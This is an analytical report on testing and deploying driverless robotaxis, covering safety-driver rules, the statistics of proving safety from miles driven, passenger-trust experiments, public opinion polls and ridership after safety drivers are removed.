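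Neither document is law in itself. California's rules on test drivers mention neither of them but make some of the same practices compulsory. According to California DMV, a test driver must:

- have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point
- not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone
- have had no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years
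- know the limitations of the system
- complete training that includes time at the wheel with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from dangerous situations

These conditions would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber's safety driver had been trained and had completed the route 73 times. The sections on test drivers do not require a camera that monitors attention, and they limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks. Oddly, the same draft requires companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue in remote drivers but has no similar requirement for a person in the driver's seat. After Tempe, the NTSB wanted states to require a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers.

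In some places, voluntary guidance can have some legal effect. New York City, which issues its own testing permits, appears to require applicants to follow J3018. Britain's code of practice is not law, but after a crash a court may consider a company's failure to follow it.

### Why supervised miles don't settle the question

A long record of safe driving with a safety driver measures the car and the driver together, so it can't show on its own whether the car would be safe without the driver. When the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so the same clean record could come from an excellent car or from a poor car with an excellent driver. Replays like Waymo's can only estimate what would have happened.

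Companies can measure safety by counting takeovers, but the count depends on what they tell their safety drivers. Suppose two companies test identical software for 50,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 100 times. The second tells them to wait until a collision is imminent, as Uber did, and they take over ten times. The second company's car appears ten times better, although its tests are more dangerous. A regulator that rewards low counts would encourage other companies to give their drivers the same instruction.

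California has responded by replacing disengagements in its permit applications with "system failures", meaning malfunctions that prevent the automated driving system from driving reliably. Companies no longer have to report takeovers made only as a precaution, so they have less reason to discourage drivers from making them. But the new measure may not cover the software's errors of judgement. In Tempe, Uber's software failed to predict where a pedestrian was going even though it worked largely as designed, so a company could argue that this was not a malfunction.

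### How many miles would be enough?

Even if supervised miles measured the car alone, a company would need a huge number of them to prove that its cars rarely kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *R* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*Rn*). To be 95% confident that its cars are better than this rate, a company must drive far enough without a death that cars at the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

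*n* = −ln(0.05) / *R* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive this distance, even if it ran day and night at 25 mph. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe nearly 100 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

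Less severe crashes are more common, so a company needs fewer miles to compare them. The same formula gives these distances for the human crash rates that Waymo uses as its benchmark:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

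California's minimum of 50,000 miles is far below even the last of these. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the company can be 95% confident only that crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. An average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The requirement can therefore exclude very poor systems, but a car much more dangerous than a human driver can easily meet it.

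The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but developers update their software constantly. No company would ever finish if it had to restart the count after each major update, but if it never had to restart, it could rely on miles driven by software it had long since replaced. A reasonable compromise is to count old miles only where the new version performs at least as well in simulation, although the result would then depend on the simulator.

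Waymo's driverless fleet had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but only because Waymo had removed the safety drivers years earlier. A company can't collect driverless miles until it takes the driver out, so it has to base that decision on other evidence.

### What companies use instead

Simulation lets engineers test a car in thousands of dangerous situations without risking anyone's life. They can repeat a near miss with the pedestrian walking faster, or check that a new version of the software has not lost any of the old one's abilities. The main weakness is that a simulator contains only the hazards its engineers have thought of or recorded, so they may not test for one they never imagined, such as a pedestrian trapped under the car. It can also make sensors look too reliable and other road users too predictable.

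Closed-course tests use a car's real sensors, brakes and tyres. According to Infobae, Nuro ran its cars with nobody on board at a course in Las Vegas before it did so in public, and staged pedestrian crossings and right-of-way violations. Such tests can show whether a car stops safely without a driver's help, which supervised driving on public roads rarely shows. But staff can stage only a limited number of situations, and dummies don't reproduce the way people hesitate or change their minds.

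In a safety case, a company brings this evidence together and should explain why it is enough. For example, the company might argue that its cars can handle cyclists, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and a record of real encounters. A reviewer can then look for gaps, such as cyclists at night or in the rain. This makes a safety case more useful than a single mileage figure, because the reviewer can see what the company has not tested.

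The company writes the safety case itself and wants it to succeed, so it can choose favourable evidence. A long document may also look thorough even if it leaves out an important hazard. Independent reviewers would help, especially if the company had to show them its failures as well as its successes. California allows the DMV to consult such reviewers but does not require it to.

Companies also reduce the risk by limiting where and when the cars drive. In 2022, California allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers with a safety driver on selected San Francisco streets, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at up to 30 mph. Waymo could drive at any hour and at up to 65 mph. Neither could operate in heavy fog or rain. A car with good brakes needs about a fifth as much distance to stop from 30 mph as from 65 mph. The limits reduce the number of situations the cars must handle, but they do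 not prevent rare events such as Cruise's pedestrian crash, which happened at night at less than 20 mph.

### One area at a time, or the whole fleet at once?

Most companies remove their safety drivers one area at a time. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that Nuro's cars have no driver in four Californian cities but still have one in Houston. According to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), Waymo planned separate driverless tests in San Diego, Denver, Tampa and Las Vegas, although its cars had already driven many millions of miles elsewhere. A new city can have different weather, road markings and driving habits.

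Trucking companies can limit driverless operation to a single route. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Aurora said the truck did not need one. Removing the driver was fairly easy to reverse because Aurora had only a few trucks on one route, and it would be much harder to reverse for a company that had dismissed hundreds of safety drivers.

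The number of driverless cars matters as much as the area. Suppose the software has a hidden fault that causes a crash once every 500,000 miles, each car drives 150 miles a day, and engineers need two weeks after the first crash to find the fault and fix it:

| Driverless cars | Average time to the first crash | Further crashes expected during the two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 months | 0.04 |
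| 1,000 | 3.3 days | 4.2 |

The larger fleet reveals the fault much sooner, but causes about four more crashes before engineers can fix it, unless the company stops the cars. A small fleet limits the harm but may run for months without revealing a fault, so a trouble-free start is weak evidence that the software is ready for a larger fleet. It makes sense to add cars in steps small enough that the company can quickly stop them or supervise them again.

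A staged rollout can also produce better evidence. If a company removes the driver from a random half of its cars and runs all of them with the same software on the same streets, it can compare the two halves. Companies tend instead to begin with the easiest streets and the best-tested cars. This is safer, but it makes the driverless cars look better than they would elsewhere, and their record provides little evidence of how they will perform on the harder streets to come.

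Cars in different areas usually run the same software, so a gradual rollout offers little protection against a fault that appears everywhere at once. After its pedestrian crash, Cruise had to recall 950 cars because any of them might have responded to a collision the same way. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, location, speed or operation in bad weather when safety requires it. In August 2023, two months before the crash, the agency had only asked Cruise to scale back.

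## Rides with and without an attendant: experiments on passenger trust

A company with a permit to remove its safety drivers still needs passengers who are willing to ride without them. In surveys, many people say they would refuse. Volunteers who have ridden without visible staff were mostly relaxed, but hardly any were truly alone. No published study seems to have randomly assigned robotaxi riders to cars with or without a safety driver.

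### Trust, perceived safety and willingness to ride

Perceived safety is a passenger's belief that they will not come to harm in the vehicle. Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues (2021) explain in *Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers* that trust also includes relying on the vehicle to arrive on time and stop in the right place. Willingness to ride is a decision that also depends on other things, such as the fare, so someone may take a car they only half trust because it is cheap.

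Researchers mostly measure all three by asking people. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, asked passengers to rate how worried they were about their own safety from 1 to 6. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, averaged the answers to six statements into one trust score. One of the statements was "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle", so the score partly measures perceived safety. Zoellick (2021) points out that Nordhoff and colleagues instead treated trust as one part of perceived safety.

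Trust can also vary within a trip. The interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) covered trust separately for hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off, since a passenger may trust a car in traffic but doubt that it will find them. Two studies of trust may therefore measure different things if they ask about different stages of a trip.

### Crashes, strangers and having no help

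Passengers without a driver may fear a crash, other passengers, or being stranded with nobody to help. In *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, Yin, Cherchi and colleagues (2024) measured fear of crashes and fear of crime separately. They surveyed 509 people in Newcastle, England, and 544 in Toronto. Each respondent chose eight times between an automated taxi and an ordinary one, which differed in fare, travel time and waiting time, and also rated statements about vehicle failures, crime and trust.

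Both kinds of perceived safety raised trust, which in turn made people more likely to choose the automated taxi. The researchers' coefficients can be converted into money by multiplying the effect of safety on trust by the effect of trust on choice, then dividing by the effect of the fare. For vehicle safety in Newcastle, and assuming that the model counts fares in pounds, this gives

0.783 × 2.19 / 0.446 ≈ £3.80.

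A one-point rise in perceived vehicle safety therefore affected people's choices about as much as a fare cut of £3.80:

| One-point rise in | Newcastle | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived vehicle safety | £3.80 | C$8.80 |
| Perceived personal safety | £1.50 | C$4.00 |

Fear of crashes seems to matter more than fear of crime, though a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. Also, two of the three statements on personal safety were about cameras and emergency buttons rather than the missing driver. The survey did not offer a taxi with an attendant, so it cannot show how much an attendant would reduce either fear.

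In Finland, however, 64% of people who had just ridden in a shuttle bus felt less secure on board than on an ordinary bus, according to *Passenger's subjective traffic safety, in-vehicle security and emergency management* (Salonen, 2018). Traffic safety was not a problem for them. Women rated their experience lower than men did, but the reported statistics imply that sex explained only about 4% of the variation in how secure passengers felt. Passengers saw no significant difference between the two kinds of bus in how emergencies were handled, according to UIC's *Finland is at the forefront of research in autonomous buses*. The University of Eastern Finland's *Pioneering study explores passengers' experiences of self-driving cars in winter conditions* summarises a later Finnish study in which men and women did not differ significantly on traffic safety, security or emergencies.

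Salonen's shuttle probably had a steward on board, since Luger-Bazinger and colleagues, writing three years later, knew of no earlier study of a shuttle without one. If it did, either the steward reassured passengers less than a bus driver would, or the passengers were thinking of a future bus with no staff.

Some passengers need an attendant more for help than for protection. Blind and partially sighted people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) worried about finding a silent car, about doors that open by themselves and about working out where they were after drop-off. An attendant could help with all of these without touching the controls. Staff on today's shuttles already do much of this work. *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses* lists "informant" and "psychologist" among their roles, alongside "driver" and "technician".

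### The hidden steward in Berlin

Most early studies of automated shuttles had a visible steward on board, who may have made passengers feel safer than they would have alone. Nordhoff and colleagues tried to remove this influence by disguising the steward. Their shuttle, an EasyMile EZ10 called Emily, shared a 1.5-kilometre route around a Berlin office campus with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It averaged 10 km/h and never exceeded 13 km/h.

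The shuttle still needed a steward to supervise it and to drive it around parked cars. The researchers introduced this person as a "minute writer" who was there to take notes. An interviewer also rode along and asked questions. In total, 119 people took part, alone or in groups, over 62 rides that lasted 37 minutes on average. They filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

The Berlin shuttle drove itself, and the researchers hid only its supervisor. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, by contrast, a hidden person does the driving. *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020), for example, simulated a robotaxi with an electric car whose driver the passengers could not see.

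Passengers reported little worry about their own safety, with an average of 1.68 on the scale from 1 to 6. They worried more about people outside the shuttle, with an average of 2.57. In the interviews, they attributed their calm to the low speed, the smooth braking, the enclosed campus and their general faith in technology. Several doubted they would feel the same in faster traffic. Some were uncomfortable with the thought of sharing such a small cabin with up to eleven strangers.

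The researchers invited passengers to try the emergency stop button, and on 28 of the 62 rides somebody did. Passengers said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that curiosity, distrust or a feeling of responsibility for an unsupervised vehicle could explain this, and they take it as a sign that passengers believed the shuttle was driverless. Some comments support this interpretation. One passenger's first association was "there is no driver here", and another compared the shuttle to driverless underground trains. But the researchers did not ask people directly, in the interview or the questionnaire, whether they believed it, and passengers may have pressed the button simply because they were invited to. The researchers also do not explain how the "minute writer" drove around a parked car without giving the secret away.

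The study has no comparison group. Nordhoff, de Winter and Madigan (2018), in *User acceptance of automated shuttles in Berlin-Schoneberg*, had earlier surveyed 384 people who rode a shuttle with a visible steward in the same part of Berlin, and those riders were also positive. The two studies asked different questions, so comparing their scores cannot show how seeing the steward affected riders. In the later study, a visible steward could not have reduced worry much, because the average was only 0.68 points above the scale's minimum of 1.

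The passengers were also inclined to view the ride favorably. The researchers recruited them from earlier car-sharing and electric-vehicle projects and from a group called "Taking a ride with an Automated Vehicle in Berlin". Most were under 41, and 83 of the 119 had a degree. Even without a steward, they could see two other adults on board who seemed calm.

### With an employee, two-thirds; without one, 13%

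In surveys, people who have not ridden in a driverless vehicle are far more wary. Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019), in *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses*, asked 891 members of a University of Pennsylvania transit pass scheme whether they would ride driverless buses in the Philadelphia region. Two-thirds said they would if an employee was on board to monitor the bus and help passengers, but only 13% would ride with no employee. If everyone willing to ride without an employee would also ride with one, about 54% of the sample would ride only with an employee on board. Men and people aged 18 to 34 were more willing to ride than women and older people.

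This is the largest effect of staff in any of these studies, but the employee in that comparison was there both to prevent crashes and to deal with problems such as drunk passengers, so the result does not show which role mattered to people. Asking people directly about riding with and without staff also draws their attention to the difference, so they may object to an empty driver's seat more in a survey than they would on their commute.

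Luger-Bazinger and colleagues carried out the nearest thing to a test of the second case. In September 2019, they put 16 volunteers in an EasyMile shuttle near Salzburg with no steward, hidden or otherwise. Austrian law required a steward on public roads, so they used a closed track 150 metres long. Each person took four rides of about 90 seconds:

- alone
- with an actor who played loud music and sat too close
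- in an overcrowded shuttle, unless they chose to wait for the next one
- in a shuttle that stopped without warning for about six minutes

After every ride, all of them said they felt "safe" or "very safe". Even on the ride with the actor, only 16% of their comments about what had affected their sense of safety mentioned him. When the researchers asked what would make them feel safer, almost half of the suggestions were about contact with the control room. Everyone wanted this if the shuttle stopped unexpectedly, but only five wanted it for information about the route. One asked for a steward on board throughout.

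Even if all 16 volunteers felt safe, up to about 17% of similar volunteers could still feel unsafe. The volunteers also knew that people in a control room were watching and that the track was empty, and at least one could tell that the actor was playing a part.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the Salzburg result covers only people who had agreed to ride. If 13% of a city's residents were willing to ride without staff and all of them enjoyed it, every passenger surveyed would report being satisfied, even though the other 87% of residents were unwilling to ride.

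Rides with an attendant can also raise trust. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, older adults took a 90-minute trip with an operator on board. Afterwards they trusted automated vehicles more and were less suspicious of them. Anxiety was low and did not differ significantly between the more and less automated phases, though a few people became more anxious at highway junctions when the shuttle did 95% of the driving.

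### First rides in Guangzhou's robotaxis

The most informative robotaxi study comes from Guangzhou in southern China. In late 2023, Wang and colleagues took 30 people who had never been in a self-driving car on a 15-kilometre trip through city traffic, in Pony.ai robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.13. Willingness to use and pay for robotaxis also rose among men, by 0.69 points, but not significantly among women, of whom there were only ten.

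Part of the rise in scores may come from the change in wording. Before the ride, participants rated the statement that they "would feel safe" in an autonomous vehicle, and afterwards that they "felt safe" in this one. They were first guessing about the technology in general, then recalling a single uneventful 40-minute ride. A group that answered both questionnaires without riding would have shown how much scores change on their own.

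A bigger problem for the question of attendants is that two experimenters sat in the car, one of them in the front passenger seat. They had no controls, but they were in effect attendants, because participants could see that two people who knew the cars were happy to ride in one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people might react differently if they rode alone or if something went wrong.

*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes what first-time riders said and felt during the trip. The number of participants, their ages and the route match those of the earlier study so closely that many of the same people may have taken part in both. Every two minutes, riders answered a prompt about how much they trusted the car. Trust rose steadily for 11 of the 30 riders, went up and down for 16, stayed level for two and fell for one.

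Participants usually attributed changes in their trust to how the car drove. Trust went up when the car kept its distance or gave way to a scooter, and down when it changed lanes for no obvious reason or cut across the path of a bus. The screen helped some people by showing what the car had detected. The reported reasons for losing trust do not include the empty driver's seat, although a few participants arrived with a general mistrust of robotaxis.

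Other recent work covers people who already use robotaxis. Cai and Wang (2025) surveyed 336 users of Baidu's Apollo service in Wuhan and modelled how trust, cost and performance relate to their plans to use it. *Who moves with the robotaxi* analysed online comments and found that passengers described good rides and expressed trust, but practical constraints such as access rules and service area boundaries limited their use. Neither finding covers people who have chosen not to ride. The online comments also came from pedestrians, who expressed more resistance to robotaxis than interest in trying one.

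Apollo Go and the taxi company Dazhong began test rides with safety drivers in Shanghai's Jiading district in 2023, then started a trial without them in Jinqiao, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). Comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the safety driver, because the district, the year and the software also changed. To isolate it, researchers would have had to survey the same riders on the same streets before and after the driver left.

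### Why might a person on board change trust?

There are at least four plausible explanations of how staff affect trust, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The person can act | Riders feel safest with a safety driver, less safe with a monitor who can only stop the car, and least safe with an attendant who has no controls |
| The person is a sign that the car isn't ready | Riders feel safe with a safety driver but rate the car itself lower |
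| Visible takeovers lower trust | Riders who see a takeover trust the car less than those who make the same trip without one |
| Uneventful rides build trust | Trust rises about equally with and without staff |

The last of these has the best support. Trust rose after rides with an operator in rural America and after rides without a safety driver in Guangzhou. In Salzburg, passengers also mentioned the shuttle's driving style less often as the rides went on, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to it. The studies used different vehicles, people and questions, so they don't show that trust rises equally with and without staff.

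The evidence that people value having someone who can intervene is indirect. Passengers in Salzburg wanted the control room most when the shuttle stopped unexpectedly. The control room could stop and restart the shuttle, but passengers may have wanted an explanation as much as an intervention. In Philadelphia, the employee's role combined the power to intervene with customer service, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

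Nobody seems to have tested whether a safety driver makes the car look unready. One Berlin passenger assumed that any service a transport company opens must be safe. Someone who reasons this way could also take the removal of the safety driver as proof that the car is ready. That would be a poor inference in some cases. Koopman, for example, thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

The effect of takeovers on trust is hard to isolate because they tend to happen when the car is driving badly. Tesla owners quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* switched off the automation when its harsh or unpredictable driving upset their passengers. One used it less with family in the car, partly because a sudden correction might alarm them. In Guangzhou, 11 people described being in a car with nobody to take over, where sudden braking, swerves or lane changes often startled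 them. Abrupt driving may therefore lower trust whether the automated system or a person taking over causes it. A fair test would compare a takeover with an equally sharp manoeuvre by the automated system.

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by varying what the attendant can do and what passengers believe the attendant can do. The hidden steward in Berlin protected passengers without reassuring them. An attendant with no controls might still reassure passengers. If they trust the car as much with this attendant as with a safety driver, company and help explain the effect better than the ability to brake.

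The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If trust scores have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of 15 would have to differ by about one point for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the effect of the first ride in Guangzhou. Detecting a half-point difference with the same probability would take about 63 people per group. A robotaxi company that still has safety drivers in some of its cars could recruit that many in a day.

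### From slow shuttles to taxis in traffic

Shuttle studies probably underestimate the fear of crashes. A shuttle travelling at 13 km/h stops in about 2 metres under gentle braking (3 m/s²). At 60 km/h, which one Guangzhou rider gave as the robotaxi's top speed, the same braking takes 46 metres. A safety driver could matter much more to passengers at that speed, although the Guangzhou participants grew more trusting without one.

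Fear of other passengers should carry over less to robotaxis, because their passengers usually ride alone or with people they know. An attendant would be the only stranger in the car. The 2025 Guangzhou paper cites research in which people who avoid contact with strangers were keener on robotaxis, and an attendant would remove part of the appeal for them. However, a lone passenger may worry more about being stranded, as passengers were on Wuhan's expressway in March 2026.

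The people in these studies differ from the public in ways that mostly favour the technology. The Guangzhou riders were 25 on average, and the Salzburg group, though mostly over 50, included only three women. The Philadelphia survey did not rely on people who had volunteered for a ride, but all its respondents belonged to one university's pass scheme and used public transport. Magassy, in an Arizona dissertation, found that experience with ride-hailing considerably affects people's willingness to use automated services, so findings from bus passengers may not apply to taxi customers.

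The 13% figure also reflects what people said before driverless taxis were common anywhere. Saying you would refuse a ride doesn't commit you to refusing one, and some of the people who said so have probably changed their minds since. National polls and ridership figures are a better guide to such changes than another hypothetical question.

### Is an attendant's reassurance justified?

An attendant who cannot drive the vehicle can still give passengers good reason to feel more secure, because the attendant can discourage harassment, call an ambulance, help someone board and tell passengers whether to leave a stalled car.

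The reassurance is unwarranted if passengers believe that an attendant without controls would prevent a crash. They could easily make this mistake, since a uniform and a front seat suggest authority, and few people will check whether the attendant has a pedal. Monitors like those in Tesla's first Austin cars are a less clear case, because they could stop the car but not steer it.

Wrongly believing that an attendant makes the car safer does little harm during the ride, because passengers aren't supposed to supervise the car anyway. The mistake matters when they decide whether to get in. If the car is already safer than a human driver, the attendant helps a nervous person make a good choice for a bad reason. If the software is unfinished, the company is using an employee to persuade people to accept a risk that the employee cannot reduce. A company with unfinished software also has more reason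 to want an attendant, because its passengers have more to be nervous about.

Companies could largely avoid this misunderstanding by telling passengers what the person on board can do, both in the app before they book and again in the car. The Salzburg researchers told their passengers about the emergency button and the control room before the first ride, and everyone still got in. Such a notice might put off some people who would have ridden only because of the misunderstanding.

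## Public opinion and ridership during robotaxi rollouts

In February 2026, 71% of 5,119 American adults said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). By December, Waymo nevertheless had 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. A robotaxi company can grow while most people distrust its cars because it needs only a small fraction of the public as passengers, though everyone else still has to share the streets with the cars.

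### Fear before and after the two crashes

Only polls that repeat the same question can show a trend. Pew found that 23% of Americans would be at least somewhat comfortable in a driverless car. Later in 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 31% would be very or fairly comfortable, according to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*. The gap could reflect a real change or just the polls' different answer options.

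AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked about fear of self-driving cars for about a decade:

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | A year before the Tempe crash |
| Last survey before Tempe | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Weeks after Tempe |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | Months before the Cruise crash |
| 2024 | 66% | Months after the Cruise crash |
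| January 2025 | 61% | |

Fear rose by ten points after the Tempe crash, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Chance alone would rarely produce such a rise. AAA's 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, and the margin for the difference between two surveys of that precision is 4.4 × √2, or about 6 points.

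But fear had dropped 15 points before the crash, from the 78% reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017). Even after Tempe, fear was lower than in early 2017. Opinion could evidently change substantially for other reasons, so the timing of the later rise doesn't prove that Tempe caused it.

A before-and-after poll also cannot separate the effects of events that happen close together. AAA interviewed people in the first week of April 2018, after both the Tempe crash and a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, according to TechYes. It had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about either crash. AAA also asked about fully self-driving vehicles, while the car in Tempe had a safety driver, so the poll cannot show whether people lost confidence in the software or in the idea of supervising it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that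 a year later, AAA's engineering director suggested people might still be afraid because of the attention given to incidents, or simply because they feared the unknown.

Fear did not rise in the series after the Cruise crash of October 2023. It had already risen by 13 points to 68% in the edition published earlier that year, according to Self Drive News. It then fell to 66% and 61%, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). In AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* (2024), AAA linked the higher fear of recent years to well-publicized incidents. Such incidents may raise fear in general, but the Cruise crash cannot explain a rise that came before it. Fear might still have fallen faster without the crash.

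J.D. Power, a market research company, scores Americans' confidence in automated vehicles out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026). Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so learning more about the technology did not noticeably raise confidence in it. J.D. Power also found that trust depends on the task, with 54% of people having high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food but only 31% to transport children.

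AAA's most recent figures come from a separate survey by its research foundation, which asked roughly 2,000 people the same questions every year from 2019 to 2025. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports that comfort with fully automated taxis and trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell over that period, while trust in Level 2, where the owner supervises the car, rose. The taxi question described a Level 5 car that can drive anywhere at any time. No company offers such a car, so the answers may not apply fully to existing services.

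The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers twice, near the beginning and end of the period. Its percentages imply that 107 of them preferred Level 4 or 5 for their own car at first, but 80 did later. These drivers do not necessarily represent the country, and the full sample showed no significant fall in that preference. Still, there is no sign that Americans grew keener on cars without a supervisor as robotaxis spread.

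### Do people trust the cars because they have ridden in them?

People who have ridden in a robotaxi are far more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, about 7% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car. J.D. Power (2024) had found a similar gap two years earlier:

| Survey | Answer | Riders | Non-riders |
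|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| J.D. Power, 2024 | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

Self-selection could explain the whole gap, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to book one. Suppose that riding had changed nobody's mind. Batur and Pendyala's figures would then mean that about 5% of adults were comfortable and had ridden, while 2% were not comfortable and had ridden anyway. About 25% of all adults are comfortable riding alone, so the share of each group who had tried a ride would be:

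- comfortable people: 5.0 / 24.7 ≈ 20%
- everyone else: 2.0 / 75.3 ≈ 2.6%

People who were comfortable with robotaxis would have been about eight times as likely to ride in one as people who were not. This is plausible because riding is voluntary.

Riders differ from other people in ways that have nothing to do with the ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or older. Among people with graduate degrees, the share was 18.1%. YipitData (2026), which analyses electronic receipts, found that people who took up Waymo had already averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips in the first half of 2025, compared with 12.9 for Uber riders in the same cities who never tried Waymo.

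Riding in an autonomous vehicle probably changes some people's minds. In a survey by the car-market company Cox Automotive, 83% of riders said the experience had improved their view of autonomous vehicles, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But these riders chose to take part and had to remember their earlier opinion. The before-and-after ratings in Guangzhou are better evidence, although two experimenters were in the car.

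Living near robotaxis may also increase confidence. J.D. Power found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident, compared with 20% of non-riders in general. If the only effect of the services had been to turn the most trusting residents into riders, the remaining non-riders should have been less confident than non-riders elsewhere. Perhaps seeing the cars every day reassured them, or perhaps the companies chose cities where people already liked the technology. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to interview the same residents before and after a service opened, including those who never rode.

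Three in four people told Batur and Pendyala that they wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders were as likely to want this as non-riders. This suggests that people can enjoy a driverless ride and still want a human fallback, although wanting to take control oneself is different from wanting an employee in the car.

### Ridership grew while opinion barely moved

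Waymo provided fewer than a million trips in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research, so its ridership at least quadrupled in the year after the Cruise crash. By June 2025, it was providing more than 250,000 trips a week. Supply probably affected ridership more than public opinion did, because Waymo was expanding and Cruise had stopped competing.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. If each paid ride took 6 to 10 miles of driving, including the empty stretches between passengers, the fleet provided roughly 400,000 to 650,000 rides a week.

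This estimate casts doubt on the Cox poll. Cox found that 18% of Americans had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, while Pew had found 5% about seven months earlier. If both polls were right, some 35 million adults took their first robotaxi ride in those seven months, which would mean about two or three first-time riders on every Waymo trip. Cox's respondents were probably unusually interested in cars, or some of them counted other kinds of automated vehicle.

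Many of those who do ride come back. In the first half of 2026, the 268 Waymo users in YipitData's sample averaged 25.3 ride-hailing trips, 11% more than a year earlier, while their Uber trips fell by 13.8%. If nearly all their earlier trips were with Uber, they averaged five or six Waymo rides in those six months. Uber trips fell by almost as much among people who never used Waymo, so most of the Waymo rides seem to have added to Uber trips rather than replaced them. Because these figures are averages, many of the users may still have tried Waymo only once.

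In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people, 53% still said they were unwilling to use robotaxis, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. But even if half the adults in a large city refuse, the other half can keep a few thousand cars busy. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026, general opinion of Waymo worsened while more people considered using it.

None of these figures shows what happens when a service removes its safety drivers. No company seems to have published its bookings, ratings or complaints for comparable periods before and after the change. In Austin, Waymo has drawn dozens of complaints about stalling, speeding and crashing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*, but there is no comparable count from when its cars had safety drivers.

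### The driver leaves in Las Vegas

Motional, a self-driving company backed by Hyundai, could provide such a comparison. It began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas in December 2022 with an operator on board, and the companies hoped to offer driverless rides the following year, according to Reuters' *Uber, Motional launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. BOL News reported that Motional later paused the rollout to redesign its technology around large AI models. The supervised service returned on 13 March 2026, according to Visconti (2026) in *Uber bets big on self-driving with Korea and Japan on board*. Motional removed the operator on 2 December.

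Much of the service stayed the same:

| | From 13 March 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Human operator | Empty |
| Car | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Hyundai Ioniq 5 |
| Extra charge | None | None |
| Rider's choice | Accept the robotaxi or decline | Accept the robotaxi or switch to a conventional ride |
| Human help | Operator on board | Staff reached through the app or a screen |

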